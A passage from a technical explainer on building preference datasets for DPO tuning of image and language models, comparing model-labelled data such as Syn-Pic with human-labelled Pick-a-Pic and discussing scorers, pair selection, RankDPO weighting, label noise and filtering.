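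He and colleagues also found that mixing sources helps for language models. Pairing one of the policy's responses with another model's scored 2.6 points higher than pairing two of its own, and 1.4 points higher than pairing two from other models. But the source must not predict the label. The average over three benchmarks fell from 29.4 to 23.4 when the policy's response was always the preferred one, and to 15.9 when it was always the rejected one. They suspect that the policy learned to distinguish the sources rather than the quality of the responses, and that in the second case training also suppressed everything it would normally write.

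A set of pictures from several generators could have the same problem if one generator nearly always won, so it is worth counting each generator's wins before training.

The reward models also need recent images. *DyCoRM* (2026) describes a new human-labelled dataset with images from 14 generators, including GPT-Image-1 and Midjourney. Its 23,378 pairs are far fewer than Pick-a-Pic's, but they compare the kinds of images that reward models now have to judge.

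### Scoring the candidates

A developer can score the candidates with a trained reward model or an LLM judge. He et al. compared a Skywork reward model that scored 94.3 on RewardBench with an ordinary language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, that scored 84.0. The language model's labels nevertheless produced the better policy, by 1.4 points on average. This is another case where a benchmark score didn't predict how useful the labels would be, though one comparison doesn't show that judges are better in general.

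Simple instructions to the judge worked best. Policies averaged 43.5 when the judge scored one response at a time, 41.5 when it compared two, and 40.3 when it compared two using detailed guidelines and explained its verdict. Using the judge's most likely score also beat averaging five random samples by 1.9 points. He et al. suggest that sampling adds noise, but averaging should remove most of it. Another possibility is that averages rarely tie, so using them kept pairs of nearly equal responses that whole-number scores would have excluded.

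### Combining several scorers

Scorers measure different things, so a policy tuned on one can get worse on another. Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, used DPO to tune SDXL on labels from VILA, which scores visual appeal. The tuned model's pictures beat the original's 81.8% of the time on VILA, but only 46.4% of the time on VQAScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt.

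Karthik and colleagues used five scorers for Syn-Pic. Four of them (PickScore, HPSv2.1, MPS and ImageReward) were trained on human preference data, and PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic itself. The fifth, VQAScore, relies on a multimodal language model's ability to answer questions about pictures. Comparing Syn-Pic with Pick-a-Pic therefore mostly compares using human judgements through a model with using them directly.

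Karthik and colleagues used each of the five scorers to compare every pair of pictures for a prompt, then gave each picture the share of its comparisons that it won. With four pictures and five scorers, each picture takes part in 15 comparisons. Adding up the scores would not work well, because a scorer whose values range from −2 to 2 would overwhelm one whose values range from 0.2 to 0.3.

Suppose five scorers rank four pictures. Two rank them A, B, C, D. The other three use the same order, except that one puts B above A, one puts C above B and one puts D above C. A, B, C and D then win 14, 10, 5 and 1 of their 15 comparisons, which gives scores of 0.93, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.07.

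These scores ignore how wide each win was. Lee and colleagues retain some of that information by converting each scorer's gap between two pictures into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, then averaging over the other pictures. A gap of 0.1 counts as 52% of a win and a gap of 3 as 95%. This is an improvement only if the gaps reflect real differences in quality, and they warn that a reward model can classify pairs accurately while its scores are a poor measure of how good an output is.

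Another option is to label each pair by a majority vote of the scorers, as *BalancedDPO* (2025) does. The paper argues that with a weighted sum, the gradient contributions of two scorers that disagree can cancel, so the policy learns nothing from the pair. But a pair the scorers disagree on may not be very informative, and a majority-vote label doesn't record the disagreement.

A stricter rule, Pareto dominance, keeps a pair only if one output scores at least as well as the other on every scorer. *GPDPO* (2026) uses this rule to recover training pairs from responses on which several rewards conflict. In the example, A beats C and D on all five scorers and B beats D on all five, so the rule keeps three of the six pairs. Lee and colleagues use a looser version, pairing any picture that no other dominates (A or B) with any that dominates no other (C or D). This also allows B to be paired with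 C, though one scorer rates C higher.

If all the scorers make the same mistake, no voting rule can correct it. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that treating model labels as the truth can make a policy worse where those labels differ from human preferences, and uses a small set of human labels to correct the model labels.

### Choosing which outputs to compare

A developer can train on all six pairs from four outputs per prompt, but 30 outputs make 435 pairs, so some rule has to choose among them. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine such rules. For each prompt, 30 language models each wrote a response, and a small reward model estimated each response's quality and how uncertain that estimate was. The rule then picked two responses, and an LLM judge decided which was better. After each batch of prompts, the program retrained the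 small reward model on all the labels so far.

The researchers used each finished dataset to tune a copy of Tulu 3 8B with DPO and, separately, to train a new reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model in percentage points, measured by the average over four benchmarks for the policy and by the RewardBench 2 score for the reward model.

| Rule | Pair it selects | Responses labelled per prompt | Policy | Reward model |
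|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaQwen | A large Qwen model's response over a small one's | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| DRTS | One that may be the best, one that may be the worst | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | The widest plausible gap | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| MaxMin | The judge's highest and lowest | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Random | Any two | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback | The best of four and a random one of the rest | 4 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
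| DTS | Two that may be the best | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain outcome | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| MaxMinLCB | A strong response and its closest rival | 2 | 1.6 | 23.0 |

DTS and MaxMinLCB come from research on finding the best option with few comparisons. They found good responses, but training on their pairs produced worse policies than training on random pairs, because they usually compared two strong answers. The judge is more likely to mislabel such a pair, and even when the label is right, the two answers differ little in quality.

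The two new rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, pair a strong response with a weak one. DRTS draws a score for each response from its plausible range and picks the response with the highest score, then draws again and picks the one with the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the widest gap that the uncertainty allows. If A's score is 2 ± 0.2, B's is −1 ± 0.2 and C's is 0 ± 2, it compares A with C, because C's score could be as low as −2. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these rules were better than those trained on 60,000 random pairs.

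DeltaQwen did best with DPO and needed no judge, but it was by far the worst rule for training a reward model. It also did much worse with two alternatives to DPO. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to DeltaQwen always comparing the same two models.

Much of the policies' improvement was on AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge picks the better of two responses. DRTS raised the score on that benchmark by 25.9 points, but raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics by only 5.5 points.

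*AIR* supports narrower gaps. Policies trained on pairs two or three points apart on its ten-point scale scored 1.3 points higher than those trained on pairs one point apart, and 5.4 points higher than those trained on pairs at least four points apart. Differences in prompts may explain the conflict with Melikidze and colleagues' result. They used the same prompts for every rule, while in *AIR* a gap of four or more could only come from a prompt where at least one response had done badly, so the wide-gap group probably contained different prompts as well as different pairs.

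Both studies support using a good preferred response. He and colleagues got results 9.4 points higher when the preferred response scored at least 8 than when it scored 6 or less, with the gap held equal. Changing the gap size never made as large a difference. DRTS and DeltaUCB also selected strong preferred responses.

A developer who is unsure about the gap could run a small version of the experiment in *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025). For each prompt, the researchers took the responses with the lowest and highest rewards, plus those nearest the mean and nearest one and two standard deviations above and below it. These seven responses form 21 kinds of pair, and the researchers tuned a separate policy on each.

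He and colleagues also applied their recommendations one after another, using 14,000 pairs each time. Scoring responses individually raised the average benchmark score from 40.4 to 42.2. Moderate gaps then raised it to 42.6, requiring high scores to 44.0, mixing sources to 44.6, and low-variance prompts to 45.7. Here too, the benchmarks with LLM judges improved most. Arena-Hard rose by 8.7 points, but LiveBench, which has checkable answers, rose by 2.3.

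### How many candidates to sample

A larger pool of candidates contains better responses and worse ones, so it allows wider gaps. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what a Bradley–Terry reward model learns from such pairs. In the simplest case, the preferred response is the best of N samples, the rejected one is a separate random sample, and no single response is common. If F is the share of samples that a response beats, its learned score is

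(N − 1) log F + constant

A response that beats 90% of samples therefore scores (N − 1) log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59(N − 1), higher than one that beats 50%. When N is 2, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the better response 64% of the time. When N is 4 it predicts 85%, and when N is 16 more than 99.9%. The ranking is always right, but the size of the gap depends on N, the number of samples the developer drew, and not on how strongly people prefer the response. A reward model trained this way therefore can't provide calibrated probabilities.

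Wider gaps make the ranking easier to learn from few pairs, but nearly all the comparisons then involve the very best responses, and few involve two from the middle of the range. On UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 pairs with N at 16 trained a reward model as accurate as 8,192 pairs with N at 2, but the smaller dataset required twice as many responses. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when labels are cheap.

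If people do the labelling, a large N also takes more work than Pukdee and colleagues suggest. They say that finding the best of N responses takes log₂ N comparisons, which is 4 for 16 responses. But that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which would take 15 comparisons.

With reward-model labels, most of the cost comes from generating outputs. The advice from Pukdee and colleagues would then favour many prompts with few candidates each, and would count against *ActiveUltraFeedback*'s pool of 30, which reduces labelling but not generation. However, Pukdee and colleagues measured the accuracy of reward models, and the *ActiveUltraFeedback* results show that data can be good for training a policy but poor for training a reward model, so the advice may not apply to policy training.

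Keeping some mediocre candidates can also help. When Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on a safety dataset, including more low-scoring responses raised accuracy, and including more high-scoring ones sharply lowered it. Their explanation is that mediocre responses help to separate harmful answers from acceptable ones.

Two pictures from different generators differ in composition, colour and style, and the label doesn't record which difference mattered. *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026) criticises automated datasets for giving developers little control over how the paired pictures differ. It looks for close neighbours of a preferred picture, so that each pair differs in fewer ways.

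### Weighting the pairs

RankDPO trains on all six pairs for a prompt but gives some of them much more weight. The weights come from discounted cumulative gain, a measure of search results in which mistakes near the top of the list count most. If s is a picture's share of comparisons won and k is its rank, the weight of a pair is

|2^s₁ − 2^s₂| × |1/log₂(1 + k₁) − 1/log₂(1 + k₂)|

The first factor is large when the scores are far apart, and the second is large when one of the pictures ranks near the top. Changing the base of the logarithm would scale all the weights equally. For the four pictures above, with scores of 0.93, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.07, the weights are as follows.

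| Pair | Score factor | Rank factor | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over D | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 45% |
| A over C | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 30% |
| A over B | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 11% |
| B over D | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 10% |
| B over C | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 4% |
| C over D | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 1% |

The program multiplies each pair's DPO loss by its weight and sums the results. About 85% of the total weight goes to pairs that include A, so the policy mainly learns what distinguishes the best picture from the others. The three pairs the scorers disagreed on get only 16%, and a pair with equal scores would get none. The weights depend only on the labels, so they stay the same throughout training.

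Later methods use the scores more directly. LAIR, introduced in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (Wang, Ermon and colleagues, 2026), turns the reward scores for a prompt's pictures into shares that add up to one, then subtracts the average share. With four pictures, shares of 50%, 25%, 15% and 10% become weights of 0.25, 0, −0.10 and −0.15. Training raises the implied reward of pictures with positive weights and lowers it for those with negative ones. A penalty gives each picture a finite target, so training stops pushing once the policy reaches it, whereas DPO with hard labels never stops. LAIR outperformed strong preference-tuning baselines on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL.

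Lee and colleagues also set a finite target. They train the policy until the gap in implied reward between the two pictures matches the gap between their averaged win rates.

Rankings can come from human labels as well as reward models. *Towards Better Optimization For Listwise Preference in Diffusion Models* combines people's choices into a ranked list for each prompt and reports better results than pairwise DPO. A developer whose human preference dataset has several images per prompt can therefore use a ranking loss without reward-model labels.

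### How well RankDPO worked

Karthik and colleagues tuned SDXL and SD3-Medium on Syn-Pic. On GenEval, which uses an object detector to check pictures against short prompts, SDXL rose from 0.55 to 0.61 and SD3-Medium from 0.70 to 0.74. SDXL improved most on prompts with two objects, from 0.74 to 0.86, but got no better at putting objects in the right place. On T2I-CompBench, which tests combinations of attributes and objects, SDXL's colour score rose from 58.8 to 72.3 and its texture score from 53.0 to 69.7. SD3-Medium gained two or three points on each.

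On DPG-Bench, prompt following rose from 74.7 to 79.3 for SDXL and from 85.5 to 86.8 for SD3-Medium. The team also reports a higher VQAScore, but this is weak evidence because they used VQAScore to help label the training data. The other measures were not used for labelling, but they are not entirely independent, because GenEval uses CLIP to assess colours, T2I-CompBench uses a version of BLIP to assess attributes, and many image reward models start from one of these two networks.

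The strongest evidence is a user study with 450 prompts from DPG-Bench. Participants preferred RankDPO's images to the original SDXL's 59.9% of the time, and to those of an SDXL tuned on Pick-a-Pic v2 with Diffusion-DPO 56.0% of the time. If each prompt had one vote, the margin of error on the second figure would be nearly five points, so the advantage over human-labelled data is probably real but could be very small.

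SD3-Medium was a harder test because, according to Karthik and colleagues, it had already been trained with DPO on three million human preferences. Syn-Pic still improved it, so the model labels added something that those preferences had not. This doesn't show that model labels are more useful than human ones, because nobody tried training SD3-Medium on more human labels instead. Its prompt following on DPG-Bench also improved only about a quarter as much as SDXL's. One reason may be that SDXL and PixArt-Σ score far below SD3-Medium on GenEval, so it had less to learn from their images.

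To find out which choices mattered, the team tuned SDXL in several other ways and tested each version on DPG-Bench.

| Training of SDXL | Prompt following | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.65 | 0.72 |
| DPO, Syn-Pic with random labels | 75.66 | 0.74 |
| Fine-tuning on Syn-Pic's preferred pictures | 76.56 | 0.78 |
| DPO, Pick-a-Pic v2 with human labels | 76.74 | 0.74 |
| DPO, Syn-Pic with HPSv2.1 labels | 78.04 | 0.83 |
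| DPO, Syn-Pic with labels from five scorers | 78.84 | 0.81 |
| The same, with weights based on scores only | 79.15 | 0.82 |
| RankDPO | 79.26 | 0.81 |

RankDPO improved prompt following by 4.6 points in total. Replacing random labels with those of a single scorer accounts for 2.4 points, and adding the other four scorers accounts for 0.8. The ranking loss adds only 0.4, about three-quarters of it from the score factor. A developer short of time could therefore get most of the benefit from one good scorer and ordinary DPO. HPSv2.1 alone gave the best visual quality. Ordinary DPO on Syn-Pic beat DPO on Pick-a-Pic v2 by 2.1 points, which Karthik and colleagues attribute to Syn-Pic's better pictures.

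### What the labels cost

Karthik and colleagues estimate that Pick-a-Pic v2 cost nearly $50,000, based on 959,000 comparisons at five cents each. Syn-Pic cost less than $206, with $186 spent on generating pictures and under $20 on running all five scorers. Using GPT-4o to compare the pictures would have cost over $450 for image processing alone.

The total costs differ by a factor of more than 230, but the datasets differ in size. Syn-Pic's 58,000 prompts give 348,000 pairs, so each pair cost about 0.06 cents, roughly 85 times less than a human comparison. The team estimated that building the dataset took ten days on one A100 GPU, which implies a price of about 86 cents an hour. At $2 an hour, it would have cost about $480. Tuning SDXL took another six days, compared with 30 for Diffusion-DPO on the human data.

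## Why model-labelled data can beat a larger human dataset

SDXL produced better pictures after tuning on Syn-Pic than on Pick-a-Pic v2, even though Pick-a-Pic has over four times as many images. The two training runs differed in many ways besides the source of the labels, so this result doesn't show that model labels are better than human ones. The counts in the table come from Karthik and colleagues.

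| | Pick-a-Pic v2 | Syn-Pic |
|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | One person's choice per comparison | Votes of five scorers |
| Human judgements behind the labels | Pick-a-Pic's own | Pick-a-Pic's, through PickScore, plus the data behind three other scorers |
| Generators | Older models | SDXL, SD3-Medium, Stable Cascade, PixArt-Σ |
| Picture size | 512 pixels a side | 1,024 pixels a side |
| Images | 1,025,015 | 232,000 |
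| Comparisons | 959,000 | 348,000 |
| Comparisons per prompt | About 17 | 6 |
| Form of the data | Separate pairs, some of them ties | A ranking of four pictures, with scores |
| Loss | Ordinary DPO | DPO with a weight on each pair |
| Tuning time on A100 GPUs | 30 days | 6 days |

The prompts were the same, but Karthik and colleagues probably took their human-labelled model from Wallace and colleagues instead of training a new one with their own settings. Its scores on all three DPG-Bench measures are identical to those of the SDXL model that Wallace and colleagues tuned.

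Training on Syn-Pic with ordinary DPO removes the difference in loss function, and the advantage in prompt following is still 2.1 points. Several mechanisms could explain this advantage, but only some are reasons to prefer a model's judgement to a person's.

### Better outputs to learn from

Syn-Pic's improvement in visual quality depended on both its pictures and its labels. SDXL's score improved only slightly when it was trained on pictures from four generators with random labels, on its own pictures with the scorers' labels, or on Pick-a-Pic's older pictures with human labels. Combining pictures from several generators with the scorers' labels produced a large improvement. These results are not evidence that people would have been worse at identifying the better pictures.

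For prompt following, SDXL's own pictures were nearly as useful as the mixture, possibly because they were on-policy. This matters because the DPO loss depends only on how far the preferred answer has gained on the rejected one. Suppose a policy gives answer A 10% of the time, B 10% and C 80%, and the dataset contains only pairs in which people prefer A to B. The two tuned policies below have exactly the same loss because A has gained equally on B in both.

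| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Tuned policy 1 | 18% | 2% | 80% |
| Tuned policy 2 | 0.9% | 0.1% | 99% |

Under both policies, the odds of A against B have risen by a factor of nine. If C is a bad answer, policy 2 is worse than the policy it started from, and no amount of extra data about A and B would show this. This is a coverage problem, because the dataset lacks answers that the policy produces.

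Offline training can have this problem because it uses a fixed set of pairs. Online training keeps sampling new outputs from the policy and labelling them. In the example, most of the new samples would be C, and labels on pairs containing C would correct the policy. In theory, DPO and reinforcement learning would have the same best solution if a dataset covered every possible output, so the argument for online training depends on real datasets having gaps.

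Reward models suit online training because they are fast, but they also have to be accurate on C, which may be unlike anything in their training data. Syn-Pic is an offline dataset because the team generated all its images before training. However, a quarter of the images came from SDXL, so they covered what SDXL tended to produce at the start of training.

### Averaging out noise

Suppose each annotator picks the majority choice 70% of the time, independently of the others. In a vote of three, the majority choice wins if all three annotators pick it or if exactly two do:

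0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

A vote of three labellers therefore matches the majority preference 78% of the time, and a vote of five matches it 84% of the time. But the developer has to pay for three or five labels per pair.

A reward model can get the same benefit from single labels when many pairs differ in the same way. Suppose 1,000 pairs each show a normal hand and a six-fingered one, each pair has one label, and 70% of the labels favour the normal hand. A reward model that detects extra fingers can in effect take a majority vote across all 1,000 labels. It will then score the normal hand higher every time, even though only 70% of the labels favoured it.

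The gain is smaller for rare features, and there is none if the network memorises individual labels. If only five pairs in the dataset show a lute, what the model learns about lutes is no more reliable than a vote among five labellers, unless it can apply what it learned from guitars.

A separate reward model can help partly because it averages out contradictory human labels while learning to score outputs, before the policy sees any labels. A policy tuned directly on the human pairs also averages out this noise, but the contradictions slow its training. When 70% of labels point one way and 30% the other, the average push at the start is only 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times as strong as with consistent labels. If the other randomness in training stays the same, the policy needs about 1/0.4², or 6.25, times as many pairs to get an equally clear signal. A model-labelled dataset could therefore match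 a human one six times its size even if the reward model knew nothing beyond what the human labels contain.

Averaging removes only the errors that differ between annotators. If a mistake in a fluent answer is hard to spot and only 40% of annotators choose the better answer, a majority vote of three is right 35% of the time and a vote of five is right 32% of the time. A reward model trained on a thousand such pairs would almost certainly learn to prefer the answer with the mistake.

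Shared errors also limit what a panel of scorers can achieve. Five independent scorers that each matched the majority 70% of the time would match it 84% of the time by voting. If all five gave the same verdict on half the pairs and were independent on the rest, the vote would match it only 77% of the time. Shared errors may be one reason adding four scorers to the first improved Syn-Pic's results so little.

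### The limit on what a proxy knows

A reward model's information about people's preferences comes only from its training labels and its network's pretraining. Using it to label another million pairs adds no information about those preferences, because processing data cannot increase what they reveal about their source (the data-processing inequality). If its annotators never compared hands and its pretraining contained nothing about them, its labels on hands are guesses.

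Three of the models that scored Syn-Pic's images had learned from collections of human preferences other than Pick-a-Pic. Syn-Pic therefore drew on more human judgement than Pick-a-Pic did, despite being smaller. Neither its number of images nor its labelling cost reflects this.

Pretraining can also give a model much of its information about human preferences. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, measured how much of this information is in a language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads a text. They trained linear probes, which are little more than weighted sums of those numbers, to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. Probes trained on 500 labelled pairs matched 58% to 62% of the human labels in HH-RLHF. Probes on models that had only been pretrained were about as accurate as probes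 on preference-tuned models, so the models had apparently learned most of this information before preference tuning.

Galatolo and Beloucif consider the probes' 62% accuracy close to the ceiling, because two annotators agree on only about 63% of HH-RLHF pairs. But at that level of agreement, a perfect proxy could match one person's label anywhere from 63% to 75% of the time, so the probes may still be well below the ceiling.

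Pretraining and later tuning may also teach a model the preferences of judges other than the ones it needs to predict. When simply asked which response was better, Qwen 3 14B matched 90% of the labels in Nectar and 71% in UltraFeedback, but only 47% in HH-RLHF, which is no better than chance. GPT-4 labelled Nectar and UltraFeedback, while people labelled HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF is an unusually hard test because its labels reflect mixed standards, but the results still suggest that a language model may predict another language model's preferences much better than those of a particular group of people.

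Preference tuning may make this worse. Preferred and rejected responses from PRISM, whose annotators came from many countries, formed distinct clusters in a pretrained model's activations, but the clusters moved closer together after tuning. The researchers conclude that tuned models are poor judges for people whose preferences the tuning left out. They illustrate this with a plot from one small Llama model, so the effect is worth checking for in other models but isn't yet established as a general rule.

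### Five hundred labels against fifty thousand

Galatolo and Beloucif then used the probes to label about 50,000 pairs and tuned policies on the labelled data. An LLM judge compared the policies' responses. This directly tests how much pretraining can reduce the need for human labels.

In the first comparison, on HH-RLHF with DPO, the probes and the directly tuned policies used the same 500 human labels. The policies tuned on probe labels did better for four of the five models. With Qwen 3 14B, for example, the probe-labelled policy won 47% of comparisons and lost 29%. With 1,000 human labels, the directly tuned policies had still not overtaken the probe-labelled ones for most models, but with 2,500 they had for all five. Using a probe to extend 500 human labels to a large dataset was therefore roughly as effective as collecting two to five times as many human labels. For every model, the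 probe-labelled policy lost to the one tuned on all 50,000 human labels.

Many of the probe labels were wrong, but the DPO loss counted each one as certain. Label smoothing accounts for such errors by replacing each hard label with a probability that it is right. Without smoothing, the smallest model's policy trained on probe labels won 17% of comparisons with the policy trained on human labels and lost 63%. With the probability set to 60%, close to that probe's actual accuracy, it won 25% and lost 33%.

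The main result used another loss, IPO, which trains the gap between two responses towards a fixed target instead of increasing it without limit. Under IPO, training on probe labels beat training on the 50,000 human labels for three of the five models. Human judges also preferred the probe-labelled policy for Llama 3.2 3B, by 76% to 19%. However, the human study had only 250 comparisons across six match-ups, or about 40 each. The LLM judge had also favoured the other policy here, by 45% to 34%.

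A control experiment with random labels, which contain no information about preferences, casts more doubt on the IPO result. Under IPO, random labels beat probe labels for all five models on both Nectar and UltraFeedback. A likely explanation is that IPO training with these settings made the policies worse. Random labels would do the least damage because they mostly cancel out, leaving the policy close to where it started. On HH-RLHF, two of the five probe-labelled IPO policies lost to the models they started from, which fits this explanation. Probe labels may therefore have beaten 50,000 human labels only because they did less harm.

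### Removing weak pairs

Removing a dataset's worst pairs can also help it beat a larger one. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used the reward model FsfairX to check the labels in five public datasets. In four of them, FsfairX scored the preferred response higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The four include HelpSteer2, which people rated, and UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 scored, so the problem is not specific to human labels. FsfairX was trained partly on UltraFeedback, which makes its disagreement with that dataset more surprising.

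A human label isn't necessarily wrong when the reward model disagrees with it. Suppose the human labels are right for 90% of pairs and the reward model for 80%, and their errors are independent.

| | Reward model right | Reward model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label right | 72% | 18% |
| Label wrong | 8% | 2% |

The reward model and the labels disagree on 26% of pairs, about as often as in the audit. Most of the contradicted labels are right, but removing them all still improves the data. The filter keeps 74% of the original pairs, and 72% are both kept and correctly labelled, so the remaining labels are 97% accurate. A reward model that is less accurate than the labels can clean them, though it discards about a quarter of the data. This fails if the reward model and the labels make the same mistakes. Where opinion is divided, the filter also tends to delete the minority's choices, even though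 they are not mistakes.

The measured benefits were smaller than this example might suggest. Djuhera and colleagues removed the contradicted pairs from the human-labelled HelpSteer3 dataset and tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model on the rest. Average scores on two collections of benchmarks rose by 0.3 to 0.5 points. Applying the same filter to UltraFeedback raised the Llama model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 4.5 points. That figure may be inflated because some of UltraFeedback's prompts came from TruthfulQA.

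The researchers also combined pairs from all five datasets into a new one, UltraMix. It has 30% fewer pairs than TuluDPO, the best of the originals, but raised Llama's average over 14 benchmarks to 56.0, compared with 54.0 for TuluDPO. Besides applying the reward filter, they selected for well-written prompts and a better mix of tasks. The average was 52.9 without the reward filter and 51.7 with only the reward filter, both lower than with unfiltered TuluDPO.

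Another way to shrink a dataset is to drop whole prompts. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, sampled five responses to each prompt from the model they were about to tune. A reward model then estimated p, the probability that people would prefer one response to another, for every pair. The preference variance of a prompt is

average of (p − ½)² over all pairs of responses

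A tied pair of responses contributes 0 to the variance, a pair with a 70–30 preference contributes 0.04, and the maximum is 0.25. The variance is low for "Are you an AI assistant?" because the responses are nearly all alike, and high for "How to hack a computer?" because they range from refusals to instructions.

Guo and colleagues prove that a prompt's DPO update is no larger than a constant times the cube root of its preference variance. A prompt whose responses are all equally good therefore changes the policy almost not at all. But the cube root makes the limit loose, since halving the variance lowers it by only 21%. The proof also uses the variance under the current policy, while the developer measures it before training. To allow for the difference, Guo and colleagues add several error terms, one of which is six times a measure, from 0 to 1, of how far the policy has moved. Since the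 variance is never above 0.25, that term alone makes the limit uninformative once the policy has moved by about 0.04.

The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Training on the half of the Chatbot Arena prompts with the highest variance gave a 36.2% length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 33.6% for a random half. With UltraFeedback prompts, the win rates were 36.2% and 34.9%.

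In the paper's most striking result, training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts scored 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. The paper describes the labels as human, but they came from GPT-4, so the result compares two model-labelled datasets and doesn't bear on the value of human labels. The paper also didn't test a random 10%. The policy trained on the full dataset reached its best score about two-thirds of the way through training, so a small random sample might have done nearly as well.

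*AIR* (He et al.) reported the opposite, finding that prompts with low variance in scores worked better. Its responses came from several models, so high variance may often have meant that one model was weak. When all the responses come from the policy, high variance means that the policy can give a good answer but doesn't do so reliably, which preference optimisation can fix.

### Rankings and margins

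A choice between two outputs contains at most one bit of information, and a label that matches the majority 70% of the time contains only 0.12 bits about which output the majority prefers. A full ranking of four outputs can contain up to 4.6 bits, because there are 24 possible orders. Reward models can rank any number of outputs at almost no cost, which in theory gives them a large advantage. But the extra bits describe the models' scores, and are informative about people's preferences only as far as the scores reflect them.

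The gains from rankings and margins were small. RankDPO's weights barely improved prompt following. Karthik and colleagues also fine-tuned SDXL without comparisons. Weighting each picture by its HPSv2.1 score improved results by about half a point over using only the preferred pictures.

Selecting data by reward gap can hurt performance. When Djuhera and colleagues kept only the 40% of HelpSteer3 pairs with the widest reward gaps, both models got worse. Guo and colleagues found that choosing prompts by their widest reward gap gave win rates one to two points lower than choosing them by preference variance.

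### An easier target

Labels that record only the majority's choice are easier to learn than labels that record how people divide. On a pair where people split 70–30, the average DPO loss starts at 0.69 and can't fall below 0.61 with human labels, because no policy can predict which individuals will disagree. If every label records the majority's choice, the loss can approach zero. A faster or larger drop in loss is therefore poor evidence of better data. Guo and colleagues present faster-falling loss as support for choosing high-variance prompts, but those prompts also have the widest gaps between responses, which makes them the easiest to fit.

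The majority's choice is also what most evaluations reward. Suppose people split 70–30 between answers A and B, and two policies start out equally likely to give either. One learns the split from human labels with β at 1, and so gives A 70% of the time. The other learns from majority labels and always gives A. The two policies give the same answer 70% of the time, and each then wins half the comparisons. The rest of the time it is A against B, and A wins 70% of those:

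0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56

The policy trained on majority labels wins 56% of comparisons, although it contains no more information about people than the other policy. RankDPO also won 56% of comparisons against the human-labelled SDXL in the user study. The match is a coincidence, since developers usually set β much lower and image generators don't choose between two fixed answers. But the example shows that a win of this size doesn't require better labels. Training on majority labels also means that people who prefer B never get it, which the win rate doesn't reflect.

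### Isolating the labels

Researchers have mostly compared whole datasets, which can't separate these causes. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison and colleagues found that synthetic preference datasets outperformed human-labelled ones, and that datasets with separate ratings for several qualities outperformed those with a single overall judgement. Djuhera and colleagues point out that this study did not examine individual preference pairs. Their own benchmark has similar limits. Llama averaged 51.4 after training on UltraFeedback and 50.4 after HelpSteer2, but UltraFeedback has about six times as many prompts, and a judge model rated the wording of 35% of HelpSteer2's prompts as average or worse.

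To find out whether the labels caused a win, a developer can train four policies, one for each combination of old or new outputs and human or model labels. All four should use the same prompts, number of pairs, loss and training settings. People who had no part in the labelling should then compare each policy's outputs with those of the original model.

The table uses made-up win rates to show four possible results. In each row, model labels on new outputs beat human labels on old ones by 61% to 55%, so the usual comparison would look the same in all four cases.

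| What explains the win | Old outputs, human labels | Old outputs, model labels | New outputs, human labels | New outputs, model labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 55% | 55% | 61% | 61% |
| Labels | 55% | 61% | 55% | 61% |
| The combination | 55% | 55% | 55% | 61% |
| Outputs, despite worse labels | 55% | 52% | 65% | 61% |

The effect of the labels is the difference in results between human and model labels on the same outputs. In the first row it is zero, so the developer should generate new outputs and can choose the cheaper labels. In the second row, model labels add six points on either kind of output, perhaps because they average out noise or draw on other data. To test this, five people could label each pair in a sample. If their majority vote does as well as the model, the model labels probably helped by averaging out noise.

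In the third row, model labels help only on the new outputs. This could happen if the differences between new outputs are too subtle for one hurried annotator. In the last row, people's labels are better on both kinds of output, and the model-labelled dataset wins only because its outputs are newer. If the four points are worth the money, the developer would do best to pay people to label the new outputs.

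For Syn-Pic and Pick-a-Pic, results are missing for two of the four combinations of images and labels. Nobody has reported training SDXL on Pick-a-Pic's images with the five scorers' labels, or on Syn-Pic's images with human labels. Scoring Pick-a-Pic's million images would cost less than $90 at the rate paid for Syn-Pic. Human labels on 50,000 Syn-Pic pairs would cost $2,500 at five cents each. The developer would then cut the other three datasets to 50,000 pairs to match.

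PickScore may have memorised some of Pick-a-Pic's labels. Its labels on those pairs would then be partly copies of the human ones, which would hide a real difference between the two sources in this test. The developer should use pairs that were not in PickScore's training data or leave PickScore off the panel.

The evaluation also has to be large. To measure the difference between two of these win rates to within three points, the developer needs about 2,100 prompts per policy with one judgement each, nearly five times the 450 in the RankDPO user study.

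## How optimising against a reward model fails and how to detect it

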